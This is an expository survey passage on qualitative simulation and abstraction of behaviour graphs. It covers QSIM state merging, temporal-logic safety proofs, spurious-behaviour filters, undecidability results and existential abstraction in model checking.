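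Unlike Fouché and Kuipers's merged chain, DecSIM's output keeps the model's restrictions on the order of events in different components. If coolant and fuel are in separate components, their two trees don't show which liquid reaches its line first, but the links still rule out any order that QSIM would rule out. To show that the fuel can never arrive first, a program still has to search the combinations that the links allow and find that it arrives first in none of them.

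Clancy met a similar difficulty with models that switch to new equations when some condition holds. DecSIM could not handle such models. If the condition involved variables in several components, the program would have to find every combination of states that satisfied it. Clancy warned that this could cancel the benefit of simulating the components separately.

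## Choosing which distinctions to keep, 1996 to the 2000s

The merging methods of the early 1990s each remove one kind of distinction that rarely matters, such as chatter or the order of unrelated events. They can still leave too many behaviours to read, like the 200 of the heart model. In 1996, Mallory and colleagues took the opposite approach, in which the user names the distinctions to keep and the program merges the rest.

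The user chooses which distinctions to keep by giving the program rules for labelling states. One rule might label each state with the position of a variable, and another with the variable's direction of change. The program then merges neighbouring states that have the same label, where it safely can. Two states are neighbours if one leads directly to the other, or if they share a predecessor or a successor.

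The main example is a model of glucose and insulin in the blood. At the start, glucose is above its resting level and falling, while insulin is at its resting level and rising. Even with chatter removed, QSIM produced a graph of 188 states and 63 behaviours. To follow glucose alone, the user labels each state with glucose's position (above, at or below its resting level) and its direction. The merged graph has nine states. Eight form a cycle in which glucose falls below its resting level, reverses, rises above it and reverses again. In the ninth, glucose has come to rest, which can happen at once or after any number of half-cycles.

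Labelling each state with the positions of both glucose and insulin also gives nine states. In this graph, insulin lags glucose by less than half a cycle, and the two come to rest together. Like the loop for the frictionless spring, these rings don't show whether the swings are shrinking, because the labels don't record their size. The labels for each graph took three lines of code.

### When two states can safely merge

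Mallory and colleagues call a merged graph *faithful* if it neither drops nor adds paths, which makes it both complete and sound in their sense of those terms. The program merges two states into one the way Fouché and Kuipers formed an aggregate state. Such a merger never drops a path, so the program needs to check only whether it adds any.

Suppose a boiler can reach normal pressure in two ways:

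- After an ordinary start (P), it runs at normal pressure (A) and later shuts down safely (R).
- After a start with a jammed valve (S), it runs at normal pressure (B) and later bursts (Q).

The user's labels distinguish all these states except A and B, which are both labelled "normal pressure". Merging A and B into a single state, C, creates a path from P through C to Q, in which the boiler bursts after an ordinary start, and another from S through C to R. Neither path exists in the original graph, so the merger isn't faithful.

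If the valve can jam during any start, P and S can each lead to either A or B. The original graph then already contains a path from P through B to Q and one from S through A to R, so merging A and B adds no new paths between these states.

Theorem 1 gives the exact conditions. If A leads to B, the merger is safe if and only if at least one of these holds:

- B also leads to A.
- Every successor of A, apart from B itself, is also a successor of B.
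- Every predecessor of B, apart from A itself, is also a predecessor of A.

If neither state leads to the other, at least one of these must hold:

- A and B have the same predecessors.
- A and B have the same successors.
- Every predecessor of A is a predecessor of B, and every successor of A is a successor of B.
- Every predecessor of B is a predecessor of A, and every successor of B is a successor of A.

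The conditions follow from listing the routes through C. A route can enter by an arrow that used to reach A or B, and leave by an arrow that used to leave A or B, which makes four combinations. The two that enter and leave by the same state were always possible. If A leads to B, entering at A and leaving from B was also possible. That leaves routes that enter at B and leave from A, and each of the three conditions in the first list supplies an original path for them. If no arrow connects A and B, routes from A to B and from B to A both need an original path, so the second list is stricter.

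The program starts from a copy of the original graph. It merges final states that have the same label, then initial states that have the same label, and then any neighbours that pass the test, until no safe merger remains. Each check involves only two states and their immediate neighbours, and the glucose example took about a second. Because the program skips unsafe mergers, the finished graph may contain several states with the same label.

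### Results on six simulations

Mallory and colleagues tested the program on simulations that they chose for their large graphs, after they had finished designing the algorithm. Four of the simulations had run to completion:

| Simulation | Original states | Original behaviours | Merged graphs built | States in each | Behaviours in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose and insulin | 188 | 63 | 3 | 9 | 3 to 5 |
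| Batch fermentation | 131 | 83 | 5 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Space shuttle thruster system | 53 | 33 | 4 | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Chemical reactor with a warmer inflow | 36 | 10 | 4 | 4 to 13 | 1 to 4 |

These reductions depend on the labels as well as the algorithm. If every state had the same label, a graph could shrink to one uninformative state. The researchers wanted graphs that kept the essential behaviour of the chosen variables, and sometimes needed two or three attempts to find suitable labels.

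The other two simulations ran out of memory before they finished. The simulation of a controlled tank had reached 101 states, and its merged graphs have 7 to 12 states. The simulation of a chemical reactor with a more concentrated inflow had reached 3,874 states, and its merged graphs have 6 to 60. The merged graphs are faithful only to the part of each simulation's graph that QSIM had generated.

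### Dead ends and endless stays

A faithful graph can still give a false impression of what must happen. Water in the tank with an open drain may settle below the rim, settle exactly at it, or overflow. Suppose the user labels each state only by whether the water level is zero, between zero and full, or full.

The state in which the tank is filling leads to the state in which it has settled below the rim. Both have the label "between zero and full". The settled state has no other predecessor, so the third condition in the first list holds and the program merges the two. It also merges the two endings at "full". The result is a single chain:

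zero → between zero and full → full

The graph is faithful, because the behaviour that settles below the rim corresponds to a path that stops at the middle state. But merging hides this dead end, so anyone reading the chain would conclude that the tank always fills.

Mallory and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested adding a label for whether each state is final. The settled state then stays separate from the filling state, and the chain becomes a fork. The two endings at "full" still merge, since both are final, so the graph doesn't distinguish a tank that stops exactly at the rim from one that spills. The label can separate them if it also records whether the system has come to rest. It can mark unfinished states too, showing where a simulation stopped early.

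Merging states can also hide a cycle that could continue forever. Suppose a hot battery alternates between charging and resting, and may cool down from the resting state. If the user labels states only by temperature, the charging and resting states merge, because each leads to the other. The program deletes the arrows between them, which leaves only "hot" leading to "cool". The merged graph no longer shows that the battery could alternate forever without cooling. Labelling final states doesn't help, because neither of the merged states is final. A program could avoid this problem by drawing a loop on any merged state that contains a cycle.

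Both problems matter when safety depends on something eventually happening, such as a battery cooling or a relief valve opening. Faithfulness also doesn't preserve the point where an outcome becomes unavoidable. In the boiler example where either start can lead to A or B, a boiler in state B is certain to burst. After the merger, a boiler in state C may burst or shut down safely, so the graph no longer has a state where the burst is unavoidable but hasn't yet happened. A general theorem from formal verification establishes which kinds of statement a merger preserves.

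### Looking for points of no return

Environmental managers need to find such points. In *Graph Theoretical Analysis of Qualitative Models in Sustainability Science*, Eisenack and Petschel-Held (2002) searched qualitative graphs for them directly. In their example, small-scale farmers in developing countries divide their time between their own land and paid work elsewhere. Farming too intensively degrades the soil, which reduces the harvest and can push farmers to overuse the land further.

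The graph contains a large cycle from which the system can reach every other state. It also contains sets of states that the system can't leave. Some final states are clearly undesirable, such as one in which the land is completely degraded and income is lost. Others are more acceptable, such as one with no harvest but a higher income and recovering soil. The states that matter most to a manager are those from which the system can either enter a set it can't leave or stay out of one.

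Eisenack and Petschel-Held also define a *viability domain*, a set of states in which every state with successors has at least one successor in the set. A system in such a set can stay there, although it may need management to do so. With these definitions, a program can search graphs too large to draw.

To make the graphs smaller, Eisenack and Petschel-Held remove arrows for what they call marginal cases, in which changes that could happen one after another happen at the same moment. For the two painted tanks, this removes the case in which both levels reach their lines together. Such coincidences have probability zero in many systems, but if the two tanks and their taps are identical, the levels always reach their lines together. Removing these cases therefore gives up the coverage guarantee, and the researchers acknowledge that they are trading completeness for comprehensibility. They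 also warn against removing important coincidences, such as several variables coming to rest at once.

### A hazard outside the labels

The test on batch fermentation shows that the size of the graph depends on the choice of labels. In batch fermentation, cells turn glucose and dissolved oxygen into gluconic acid by way of an intermediate, gluconolactone. Mallory and colleagues built a separate graph for each of the five quantities. The graphs for cells, glucose and gluconic acid each have three states and one behaviour, while those for gluconolactone and dissolved oxygen each have five states and four behaviours.

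Anyone who saw only the first three graphs would think the process can run in just one way. All three are faithful, but if one of the four oxygen behaviours damages the cells, none of them will show it.

Building a graph for every variable doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the danger is high insulin when glucose is already low. The glucose graph contains low glucose and the insulin graph contains high insulin, but only a graph labelled with both shows whether they occur together. Covering every pair of five variables takes ten graphs, and a hazard that involves three variables needs a graph labelled with all three.

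Labelling discards every variable that the user doesn't name. This suits someone with a definite question, and Mallory and colleagues expected users to know which variables mattered. It works much less well for finding unknown hazards, because the user must already suspect a variable to see it in the graph.

A program can help by suggesting variables. In *Explanation Structures for Complex Qualitative Behavior Graphs*, Mallory and Porter say that software could supply the labelling criteria automatically. Bouwer's *Explaining Behaviour* (2005) reports that Mallory's dissertation proposed keeping four kinds of variable: those whose rates of change the model computes, those that nothing else in the model affects, those that affect nothing else, and the flows. These criteria depend on a variable's place in the model rather than on how dangerous it is.

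Mallory and Porter's program, Expound, brings back some of the omitted variables when it explains an event. In the insulin graph, for example, insulin peaks and starts to fall. Expound's explanation is that the body was at first producing insulin faster than eliminating it, but production was falling and elimination was rising until elimination overtook production. Neither rate appears in the graph's labels. The user still has to choose which event to explain, and can choose only from events in the merged graph.

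### Separating fast processes from slow ones

A modeller can also choose distinctions by how quickly things happen. Kuipers (1987), in *Abstraction by Time-Scale in Qualitative Simulation*, divided a large system into mechanisms that settle at different speeds. When simulating one mechanism, the modeller treats much slower ones as constant and much faster ones as instantaneous.

His example is how the body regulates water and sodium. One mechanism adjusts how much water the kidneys excrete and responds within minutes, while the other adjusts how much sodium they excrete and takes hours or days. The model of the water mechanism treats the amount of sodium in the blood plasma as fixed, and more sodium leads to more water after a delay. The model of the sodium mechanism omits that delay and has only an M⁺ constraint, under which the amount of water rises with the amount of sodium.

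Suppose someone starts drinking more water than usual. The program works through the consequences in three steps:

1. It simulates the water mechanism with sodium held constant. The amount of water in the plasma settles above normal.
2. It passes this result to the sodium mechanism by changing the M⁺ constraint, so that a normal amount of sodium now corresponds to a higher than normal amount of water.
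3. It simulates the sodium mechanism. The body excretes sodium, and water along with it, until the amount of water is back to normal. The amount of sodium ends up below normal.

This gives a single prediction. Simulating all the same constraints together produced too many branches to be usable. Kuipers also ran the method on three levels, with an even faster mechanism that moves water between the plasma and the surrounding tissue.

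The modeller must supply the order of the time-scales, and the prediction depends on a wide gap between them. If sodium also responded within minutes, the two adjustments would overlap, and the real behaviour might not match the prediction. The method therefore covers every behaviour only if the real system has that gap, whereas a faithful merger keeps whatever coverage the original graph had.

The program also assumes that the fast mechanism stays settled while the slow one changes. After simulating the slow mechanism, it calculates a new resting state for the fast one without simulating how it gets there. For example, a thermostat may hold a room at a steady temperature while the heating pipes slowly clog. If the temperature starts to swing wildly partway through and later settles, a calculation of the final resting state won't show the swings.

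Kuipers acknowledged that some systems probably can't be divided in this way. He cited Charles Perrow's argument that nuclear power plants and some other engineered systems are too complex and interconnected for people to understand, especially in an emergency. Struss (1993) wrote that the field still lacked a theory of temporal abstraction.

### Summaries for people who don't know what to ask

Students new to a subject may not know which variables to choose. In *Aggregation of Qualitative Simulations for Explanation*, Bouwer and Bredeweg (2002) designed a method for these students that needs no labels. It works on the output of GARP, a qualitative simulator Bredeweg developed, and keeps the events but discards their order.

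Their example is a model of the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah where trees and shrubs can gradually replace grass. The program finds the changes between successive states and then simplifies the graph in three stages. It removes a direct arrow between two states if a longer path between them contains the same events. It then replaces groups of paths that start and end at the same states and contain the same events in different orders. Finally, it merges each unbranched sequence into a single step.

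| Stage | States | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 19 | 896 |
| After removing direct arrows | 19 | 24 |
| After merging different orders | 9 | 2 |
| After joining sequences | 4 | 2 |

Most of the drop in the number of behaviours comes from the first step, which discards only the information that some events can happen simultaneously. Merging different orders of events resembles Fouché and Kuipers's second algorithm, but it doesn't require a part of the graph with a single entry and exit, so some states inside the merged paths can remain because other paths use them.

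This can remove a real possibility from a state that remains in the graph. In Bouwer's 2005 version of the example, the savannah can reach a state in which grass is scarce. In the original graph, this state can lead to two endings. In one, shrubs reach their maximum and some grass remains. In the other, the grass has died out and is only starting to return. In the merged graph, the state has an arrow only to the ending where grass remains, and the other ending can be reached only by a route that bypasses this state. A land manager who found the savannah in this state could wrongly conclude that the grass would not die out.

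Bouwer argued that the method never removes an important state, because a removed state differs from the others only in the order of events. Bouwer accepted that this holds only if the order doesn't matter. The argument fails for the coolant and the fuel, where the order determines whether an accident is possible.

The method also involves choosing how to compare paths, much like the choice of labels. When the program compared them by changes in the variables' values and directions, six states and two behaviours remained before it joined the sequences. When it compared them by which parts of the model took effect, such as the description of a particular type of vegetation, 11 states and nine behaviours remained. Students can open any merged step to see its details, which makes a poor choice easier to correct.

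There is little evidence about how well people understand these summaries. Thirty first-year psychology students used VisiGarp, a program that draws GARP's simulations without merging anything. Their average score on questions about the Cerrado rose from 42 to 67 per cent in a session of about an hour and a half. The study had no control group, so the exercises or the first test may have caused the improvement. Many students had trouble with the cluttered diagrams of the larger simulation, which suggests that merging could help, but the study didn't test this. WiziGarp, the program that added merging, was still a prototype in 2005, and Bouwer reported that few people had evaluated it.

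Mallory and Porter tested Expound with three participants and five models, and found its results more useful than QSIM's standard output. They used the kinds of questions Expound was designed to answer, so the test does little to show whether readers would notice a possibility the labels had left out.

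## What a covering list of behaviours can prove, 1992 to 2006

Shortening a list of behaviours helps only if the list contains something worth knowing. Sacks and Doyle (1992), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Qualitative Physics*, argued that the list usually doesn't. In their view, fifteen years of research had produced programs that could analyse only a handful of simple systems, whose equations mathematicians had understood before artificial intelligence existed.

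### The same few equations

Sacks and Doyle took their evidence from a collection of 55 papers that represented the state of the art through 1989. They found 37 worked examples in it and simplified the equations of each. For example, the sum of two increasing functions is also increasing, so one unknown function can replace both. The U-tube model has seven equations and four unknown functions, but it reduces to the single statement that the further the water in one arm is from its resting level, the faster it returns.

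Writing M⁻(x) for any decreasing function of x, they sorted the examples as follows:

| Simplified form | Examples | Qualitative analysis |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = M⁻(x), a quantity returning to rest | 16 | full |
| x″ = M⁻(x′) + M⁻(x), a block on a spring with friction | 11 | partial |
| two linked quantities, each returning to rest | 3 | full |
| algebra only, with no change over time | 5 | full |
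| other | 2 | partial |

The block on a spring was the most damaging case. Tracking only signs gives a loop that fits swings that die out, stay the same size or grow. Sacks and Doyle compared this to a child on a swing, who may be bored, happy or in danger. Yet the equations determine the answer. If f(v) is the friction at velocity v, the block's energy E changes at the rate

dE/dt = −v × f(v).

Friction always opposes the motion, so v and f(v) have the same sign and the energy falls whenever the block moves. The swings must therefore die out. The model contains enough information to show this, but the simulation doesn't use it.

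A vague equation can also cover systems that differ in important ways. For positive x, the rate of growth increases with x in both x′ = x and x′ = x³. But x stays finite at all finite times under the first equation, while under the second it becomes infinite at time 1/(2x₀²), where x₀ is its starting value.

Sacks and Doyle thought that scientists and engineers start with a specific equation, often a linear one, rather than a qualitative description. They compare the equation's predictions with observations and revise it until the remaining errors don't matter. They care most about where a system ends up. An *attractor* is a resting state, cycle or other pattern that nearby motions approach, and a map of the attractors and the starting points that lead to each summarises the system's long-run behaviour.

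One example was a square prism vibrating in a steady wind. It has two stable sizes of vibration, with an unstable one between them, and a small change in the starting conditions can change which stable size it settles into. A qualitative program would need hundreds of rectangular regions to capture these three vibrations. Sacks wrote a program that found them in a few seconds by choosing which numerical simulations to run. A similar program by Kenneth Yip solved an open problem in fluid dynamics.

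These programs don't prove that they have found every behaviour. Sacks and Doyle accepted this, because experts routinely rely on strong numerical evidence. They thought guaranteeing coverage was not worthwhile, because a simulator that has to allow for every wild behaviour its equations permit can conclude little about ordinary ones. In their reply to critics, they wrote that people try to consider every logical possibility only when the stakes are very high, and usually only after a disaster.

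### What the defenders said

The journal *Computational Intelligence* published several replies to the survey. In *The Physics of Futures Past*, Forbus (1991) objected that prediction was only one of the field's goals. His own programs started from a description of containers and pipes and had to determine which equations applied. This was much of what the programs did, and it was missed by counting the equations at the end. The survey had also left out examples published without equations, such as a steam plant.

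Forbus also disputed the idea that experts need differential equations. Car mechanics and power plant operators reason well about complicated systems without solving them. An airline pilot with a failing engine needs to know what else may fail, but engineers had few accurate numerical models of engine faults. A controller for hardening composite parts had to keep the furnace fairly cool until the parts stopped giving off gas, and could then raise the heat. By detecting this qualitative change, the end of the gas release, it worked faster and produced fewer rejects than statistical process control.

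Numerical exploration also needs many more runs as systems grow. Testing every combination of ten values for two variables takes 100 runs, but doing the same for ten variables takes ten billion. Forbus noted that, until shortly before he wrote, programs for interpreting numerical simulations had handled only one or two independent variables.

He also defended ambiguity. He compared an envisionment to a grammar, which doesn't predict the next word of a sentence but does exclude many. A designer can build an envisionment before choosing any dimensions, find the dangerous states, and then choose dimensions that make those states impossible.

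In *Narrow views, old talks, new beginnings*, Williams, Shirley and colleagues (1992) also tried to clarify the field's goals. In *On Shooting Flies with Cannon Balls and Elephants with Rubber Bands*, Joskowicz (1992) proposed criteria for judging reasoning methods, including parsimony and efficiency. Sacks and Doyle replied that mathematics had long met such criteria. They agreed that building models was a central problem, and said that ambiguity was a fault only when it concealed something important.

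Their criticism of the spring analysis was correct, and their approach gives far more information about a system with a well-tested equation. But their exception for very high stakes covers much of hazard analysis. Simulating a thousand tanks without an overflow doesn't prove that the next one won't overflow. Whether a list of vague behaviours can provide such a proof depends on what someone is trying to prove.

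### Asking questions of a tree

Shults and Kuipers showed in 1997 how to turn a behaviour tree into a proof. The difficulty is that a logical proof is finite and discrete, but the world is infinite and continuous (Kuipers and Shults, 1994). QSIM's tree is a finite object that a program can check.

The user writes a statement in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Shults and Kuipers used a version called CTL\*, which can distinguish one possible future from all of them. Its main terms are:

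| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always P | P is true in every state of a behaviour from now on |
| eventually P | P is true now or in some later state |
| P until Q | Q becomes true at some point, and P is true until then |
| necessarily | in every behaviour that can follow |
| possibly | in at least one behaviour that can follow |

The user can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with tests on a single state, such as whether a variable is steady or the whole system is at rest.

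The main theorem applies to *universal* statements, which make claims only about all behaviours. If such a statement is true of a closed tree, it is true of every solution of every equation in the family, because each solution matches some path in the tree, by the coverage theorem, and the statement is true on every path. Spurious paths don't invalidate the proof, but the statement has to hold on them too.

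In a closed tree, every behaviour ends at rest, in a cycle or with a switch to another model. According to the slides *Scaling Up in Size and Knowledge*, on work by Kuipers and his colleagues, the program must also follow each cycle one extra time before checking the statement.

### A tank that never overflows

For the tank with an open drain, the safety statement is:

necessarily (always (not (the amount is at full and increasing)))

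The original tree has three behaviours, and in one of them the tank ends up full and still filling. The statement is therefore false of the tree, and the tank may overflow.

Now suppose the modeller adds that a full tank would drain faster than the tap could fill it. As the level rises, the outflow must equal the inflow before the tank is full. That leaves one behaviour with three states:

1. The amount is zero and increasing.
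2. The amount is between zero and full, and increasing.
3. The amount is between zero and full, and steady.

The amount is not at full in any of the three states. The last state is at rest, so the tree is closed and the theorem applies. Checking these three states therefore proves that no tank fitting the description overflows, whatever its size or the exact relation between its contents and its outflow.

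The slides apply the method to a tank with an adjustable drain. A controller closes the drain when the level is low, opens it fully when the level is high, and adjusts it gradually in between. QSIM produced one tree for each of these three rules, with 3, 34 and 21 behaviours. The checker confirmed that the level always rises when below the target range and always falls when above it. It also confirmed that, under the middle rule, the level reaches the target range and comes to rest there in a stable state.

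These proofs depend on limits on the inflow. When the level is high, for example, the inflow must be less than what the fully open drain can remove at the top of the target range. If a flood exceeds that limit, the proof no longer applies.

Another controller in the slides shows that the result depends on how the property is worded. Its tree has 17 behaviours, and the system comes to rest in 12 of them, so the checker can't confirm that the system always settles. But in all 17, the controller's error is zero whenever the system is at rest. If the tree is closed, this proves that the controller never settles at the wrong value, though it might not settle at all.

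### Why "possibly" is harder

Sometimes an engineer needs to show that something can happen, such as a relief valve opening. The statement would be "possibly (eventually (the valve is open))". The checker can find a path that makes this true, but the path may be spurious.

The frictionless spring provides an example. In QSIM's basic tree, some later swings are larger than the first, so "possibly, a later swing is larger" is true of the tree. It is false of every real spring. Kuipers therefore limits the method to universal statements. The checker's answers have these meanings:

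| Statement | If true of the tree | If false of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| necessarily P | P is true of every behaviour of every system in the family | undecided |
| possibly P | undecided | P is false of every behaviour of every system in the family |

The theorem also doesn't cover statements that combine the two terms. For example, "Whatever happens, the operator can still reach a safe shutdown" means that a path to shutdown exists from every reachable state, so it contains an implicit "possibly".

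A numerical simulation can fill this gap, because one example is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. In the earlier 100-litre tank, a tap running at 12 litres a minute causes an overflow, so overflow is possible for the family. A qualitative tree can establish that a behaviour is necessary.

### Numbers and schedules

Rough measurements could also have supplied the fact that ruled out the overflow. Kuipers used Q2, an extension of QSIM that gives each landmark a range of possible numbers, and the ranges he gave for the tank's capacity, inflow and drain were enough to rule it out.

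Q2 calculates the ranges of values that landmarks would have if a behaviour happened. If two ranges for the same landmark don't overlap, it deletes the behaviour.

Q2 is less informative about time. In Kuipers's example, the tank must gain at least 5.15 units before it settles, and its net flow never exceeds 8, so filling takes at least 5.15/8, or about 0.644, time units. Q2 finds no upper limit on this time, partly because it treats filling as a single interval. A later extension, Q3, tightens the bounds by adding intermediate points. As the ranges and time steps shrink towards zero, Q3's prediction approaches the exact numerical solution.

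A program can also simulate the extremes. For the tank, these are the largest inflow with the weakest drain and the smallest inflow with the strongest drain. The level in every tank in the family must stay between the two resulting curves. Kuipers warns that such curves eventually spread too far apart to exclude anything, so they work best together with Q2 and Q3.

All these methods keep the coverage guarantee because they delete only behaviours that contradict the available numbers. They can't discard a behaviour for being unlikely. Kuipers left the use of probabilities as an open problem, since a probability distribution rarely rules anything out.

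Temporal logic can guide a simulation as well as check its results. TeQSIM, another extension of QSIM, takes temporal statements as input and keeps only behaviours that satisfy them. The modeller can specify that an inflow rises between times 2 and 3 and falls again between times 17 and 24, which QSIM's constraints can't easily express. In one example, the modeller asks only for behaviours in which a tank's level reaches the top before someone opens a valve. The modeller can then use these behaviours to work out when the valve must open to prevent an overflow.

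*Control of Hybrid Systems using Qualitative Simulation* (Brajnik, 1997) used TeQSIM to check and refine plans made up of several control actions. *Infinite Qualitative Simulations by Means of Constraint Programming* (Apt and Brand) used temporal statements to guide simulations of spatial relations, such as whether two regions touch.

Guidance limits the cases that the guarantee covers. If the modeller specifies that an operator opens the valve by time 10, the resulting tree contains no behaviour in which the operator is late, so a proof from that tree applies only to operators who act on time.

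### Removing spurious behaviours one class at a time

Spurious behaviours can prevent a proof of something true. Researchers therefore kept looking for ways to remove them without deleting any real behaviours.

One method for the frictionless spring plots the block's velocity against its displacement. The motion traces a curve, and for equations like the spring's, the curve can't cross itself unless the motion repeats exactly. If the swings shrank and then grew, the curve would spiral inwards and have to cross itself to get out again. Lee and Kuipers, and separately Struss, used this rule in 1988 to remove erratic oscillations. The rule doesn't remove oscillations that steadily grow or steadily shrink, since a simple spiral never crosses itself.

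The energy filter that Fouché and Kuipers published in 1992 removes those too. Kuipers explains that, for some models, a program can derive terms that act like kinetic energy, potential energy and work, and check whether those terms balance in a behaviour. Without friction, the block's total energy stays the same, so the block passes through the middle at the same speed every time. The filter can therefore delete any behaviour in which that speed changes.

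With friction, by the same reasoning, the block must pass through the middle more slowly each time. This would answer Sacks and Doyle's objection to the spring, but only for models from which a program can derive suitable energy terms.

Struss found another problem in 1990, which Yilmaz and Say illustrate with the constraint

A + Z = A.

If A + Z = A, subtracting A from both sides shows that Z must be zero. QSIM instead checks the signs. When A is positive, the sum must also be positive, and it can be whether Z is positive, zero or negative. QSIM therefore accepts all three, because its check treats the two appearances of A as separate quantities. A simulator needs to do some algebra to remove the impossible states.

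Say and other researchers found several more classes of spurious behaviour. Some came from mishandling a ratio whose numerator and denominator both reach zero, and others from confusing finite with infinite lengths of time. In 2003, Könik and Say showed that a model and a behaviour can together determine the relative lengths of some intervals. A behaviour is impossible if it requires the first interval to be longer than the second, the second longer than the third and the third longer than the first, even if every step looks valid.

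Yilmaz and Say saw these discoveries as good news because each one also provided a filter. Showing that a behaviour is spurious requires proving that it contradicts the model, and a program can then use that proof to rule the behaviour out. It was still an open question whether this process could ever end.

### Behaviours that no program can filter out

Kuipers suspected in his 2001 article that a limit similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem might apply. Say and Akın proved in 2003 that any program that accepts QSIM's models and has the coverage guarantee produces spurious behaviours on at least one model.

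Say and Akın's proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. For example, x² − 4 = 0 has the integer solution x = 2, but x² − 2 = 0 has none, because its solutions are √2 and −√2. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure gives the right answer for every such equation. Say and Akın showed that a perfect simulator would provide such a procedure.

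The later version by Yilmaz and Say uses fewer of QSIM's features. For an equation with one unknown, its main steps are:

1. Create exact numbers. A positive constant ONE that satisfies ONE × ONE = ONE must equal 1. Addition then gives 2, 3 and so on.
2. State the equation. For x² − 2 = 0, introduce a constant X and require X × X = 2. At this stage, X can be any real number of the chosen sign.
3. Create a clock. Let Y start at zero with velocity 1 and satisfy Y″ = −Y. Then Y = sin t, which first returns to zero at t = π, where the simulation ends.
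4. Create a second wave. Let W start at zero with velocity X and satisfy W″ = −X²W. Then W = sin(Xt), which is zero at t = π only if X is an integer.
5. Make any other value of X impossible. Require F × Y = W², and don't allow F to become infinite. At t = π, Y is zero. If W isn't zero then, F would have to be infinite, so the behaviour can't occur.

For x² − 2 = 0, the second wave is about −0.96 when the clock stops, so no behaviour satisfies the model. For x² − 4 = 0, X = 2 and the second wave is exactly zero, so a real behaviour exists.

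With several unknowns, the model adds up the squares of all their waves. The simulator runs once for each combination of positive and negative signs of the unknowns, and a preliminary step handles unknowns that equal zero. A perfect simulator would accept the starting state in at least one run if the equation had an integer solution, and reject it in every run otherwise. It would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so no such simulator can exist.

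A simulator with the coverage guarantee must keep any behaviour it can't rule out. For some equations with no integer solution, it will therefore keep a behaviour that no system can show.

Perhaps a simpler modelling language would avoid this. Say and Akın's proof used unknown increasing functions, infinite values and models that switch from one set of constraints to another. Yilmaz and Say removed such features in various combinations and found that the limit remained:

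| Constraints allowed | Can the model switch constraints? | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|
| addition, multiplication, constants | yes | every starting value is known exactly, and no value is ever negative |
| addition, constants | yes | none |
| addition, constants, derivatives | yes | no variable jumps when the constraints switch |
| addition, multiplication, constants, derivatives | no | none |

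The first three results rely on simulating a very simple computer. It stores whole numbers and has three instructions: add one to a number, set a number to zero, or jump to another instruction if two numbers are equal. Given unlimited memory, it can run any program that an ordinary computer can.

Each instruction becomes a separate set of constraints. To add one, for example, the model makes a quantity rise together with a clock variable as the clock goes from zero to one, then switches to the next instruction. The final set of constraints is contradictory because it requires a constant that equals one to also equal zero. A perfect simulator would have to reject the starting state if the program stops, since the simulation would reach this contradiction, and accept it if the program runs forever. It would thus determine whether any program eventually stops, which no procedure can do.

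Vagueness about functions doesn't cause the problem, since none of the vocabularies in the table includes an unknown increasing or decreasing function. Exact numbers don't remove the problem, and the proofs also apply to simulators that use numerical ranges. Restricting the language far enough might work, but Yilmaz and Say point out that a simulator that couldn't tell negative numbers from other numbers would report that everything is possible.

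They didn't think the result made much difference to ordinary use, because nobody gives a qualitative simulator a model as exact as the ones in these proofs. They thought the spurious behaviours that annoy users were the kind a better filter could remove. That is plausible, but the theorems don't show how often the other kind appears in engineering models.

### Clean results and alarms

In hazard analysis, a clean result from a closed tree is therefore a proof, while an alarm may be false.

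In diagnosis, too, a model is wrong for a machine if the machine's observed behaviour matches nothing in the tree, but a match shows only that the model may be right, and other models may be as well. Kuipers describes a monitoring program, MIMIC, that tracks several models of possible faults at once and drops each one when observations contradict it. One reason for this design is that operators in accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island often stick to a single explanation until it is too late.

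An engineer can try to resolve an alarm in two ways. Filters or better measurements may show that the behaviour is impossible, or a numerical simulation of one system that fits the model may produce the hazard, which shows that the alarm is real. Both methods may fail, and the impossibility theorems rule out a program that could settle every case.

The engineer can also change the design without settling whether the original tank could overflow. If a wider drain removes the overflow from the tree of predicted behaviours, the new tank is safe under the model's assumptions. The old tank may have been safe too, in which case the wider drain was an unnecessary expense.

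## Abstraction in formal verification and gene-network modelling, 2000 to 2026

Engineers who verify computer chips also get false alarms from merged graphs, and around 2000 they automated the work of resolving them. Their technique, *model checking*, represents a design as a graph of states and tests whether a temporal-logic statement is true of it, much as Shults and Kuipers did with QSIM's trees. A circuit with 100 on-off elements can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, credit Ken McMillan with the 1987 breakthrough of using compact Boolean formulas to represent whole sets of states, which let a program verify some designs with more than 10²⁰ states. Later improvements raised this to more than 10¹²⁰. Many industrial designs were still too large, so engineers also merged states,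 usually by hand.

### Existential abstraction

The standard way to merge states is *existential abstraction*. A function h assigns each state s of the original graph to a class h(s), and the classes become the states of a smaller, abstract graph. The abstract graph follows three rules:

- A class is a starting state if at least one of its members is.
- An arrow leads from one class to another if at least one member of the first has an arrow to at least one member of the second. An arrow between two members of the same class becomes a loop on that class.
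- All members of a class must agree on every basic fact in the statement under test. If the statement mentions dangerous pressure, no class may contain both safe and dangerous pressures.

Fouché and Kuipers's aggregate states follow the second rule except that they drop the loops.

If "nothing bad is ever reached" holds in the abstract graph, it also holds in the original. To prove this, suppose the original graph has a path s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ from a starting state to a bad one. Then h(s₀) is a starting class, and each step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ gives an arrow from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁), so the abstract graph has a path from h(s₀) to h(sₙ). By the third rule, every member of h(sₙ) is bad, so this path reaches a bad class.

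The proof works for any choice of classes that obeys the third rule. A poor choice can cause false alarms, but it can't hide a path to a bad state.

### A traffic light with two states

Statements that something good eventually happens need more care. Clarke and colleagues give the example of an American traffic light, which goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The goal is to prove that the light always turns red again.

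Merging green and yellow into a single class, "go", leaves two states. The arrows run from red to "go", from "go" to itself (because green leads to yellow), and from "go" back to red. The abstract graph contains a path that enters "go" and stays there forever, so the statement is false of the graph even though it is true of the real light.

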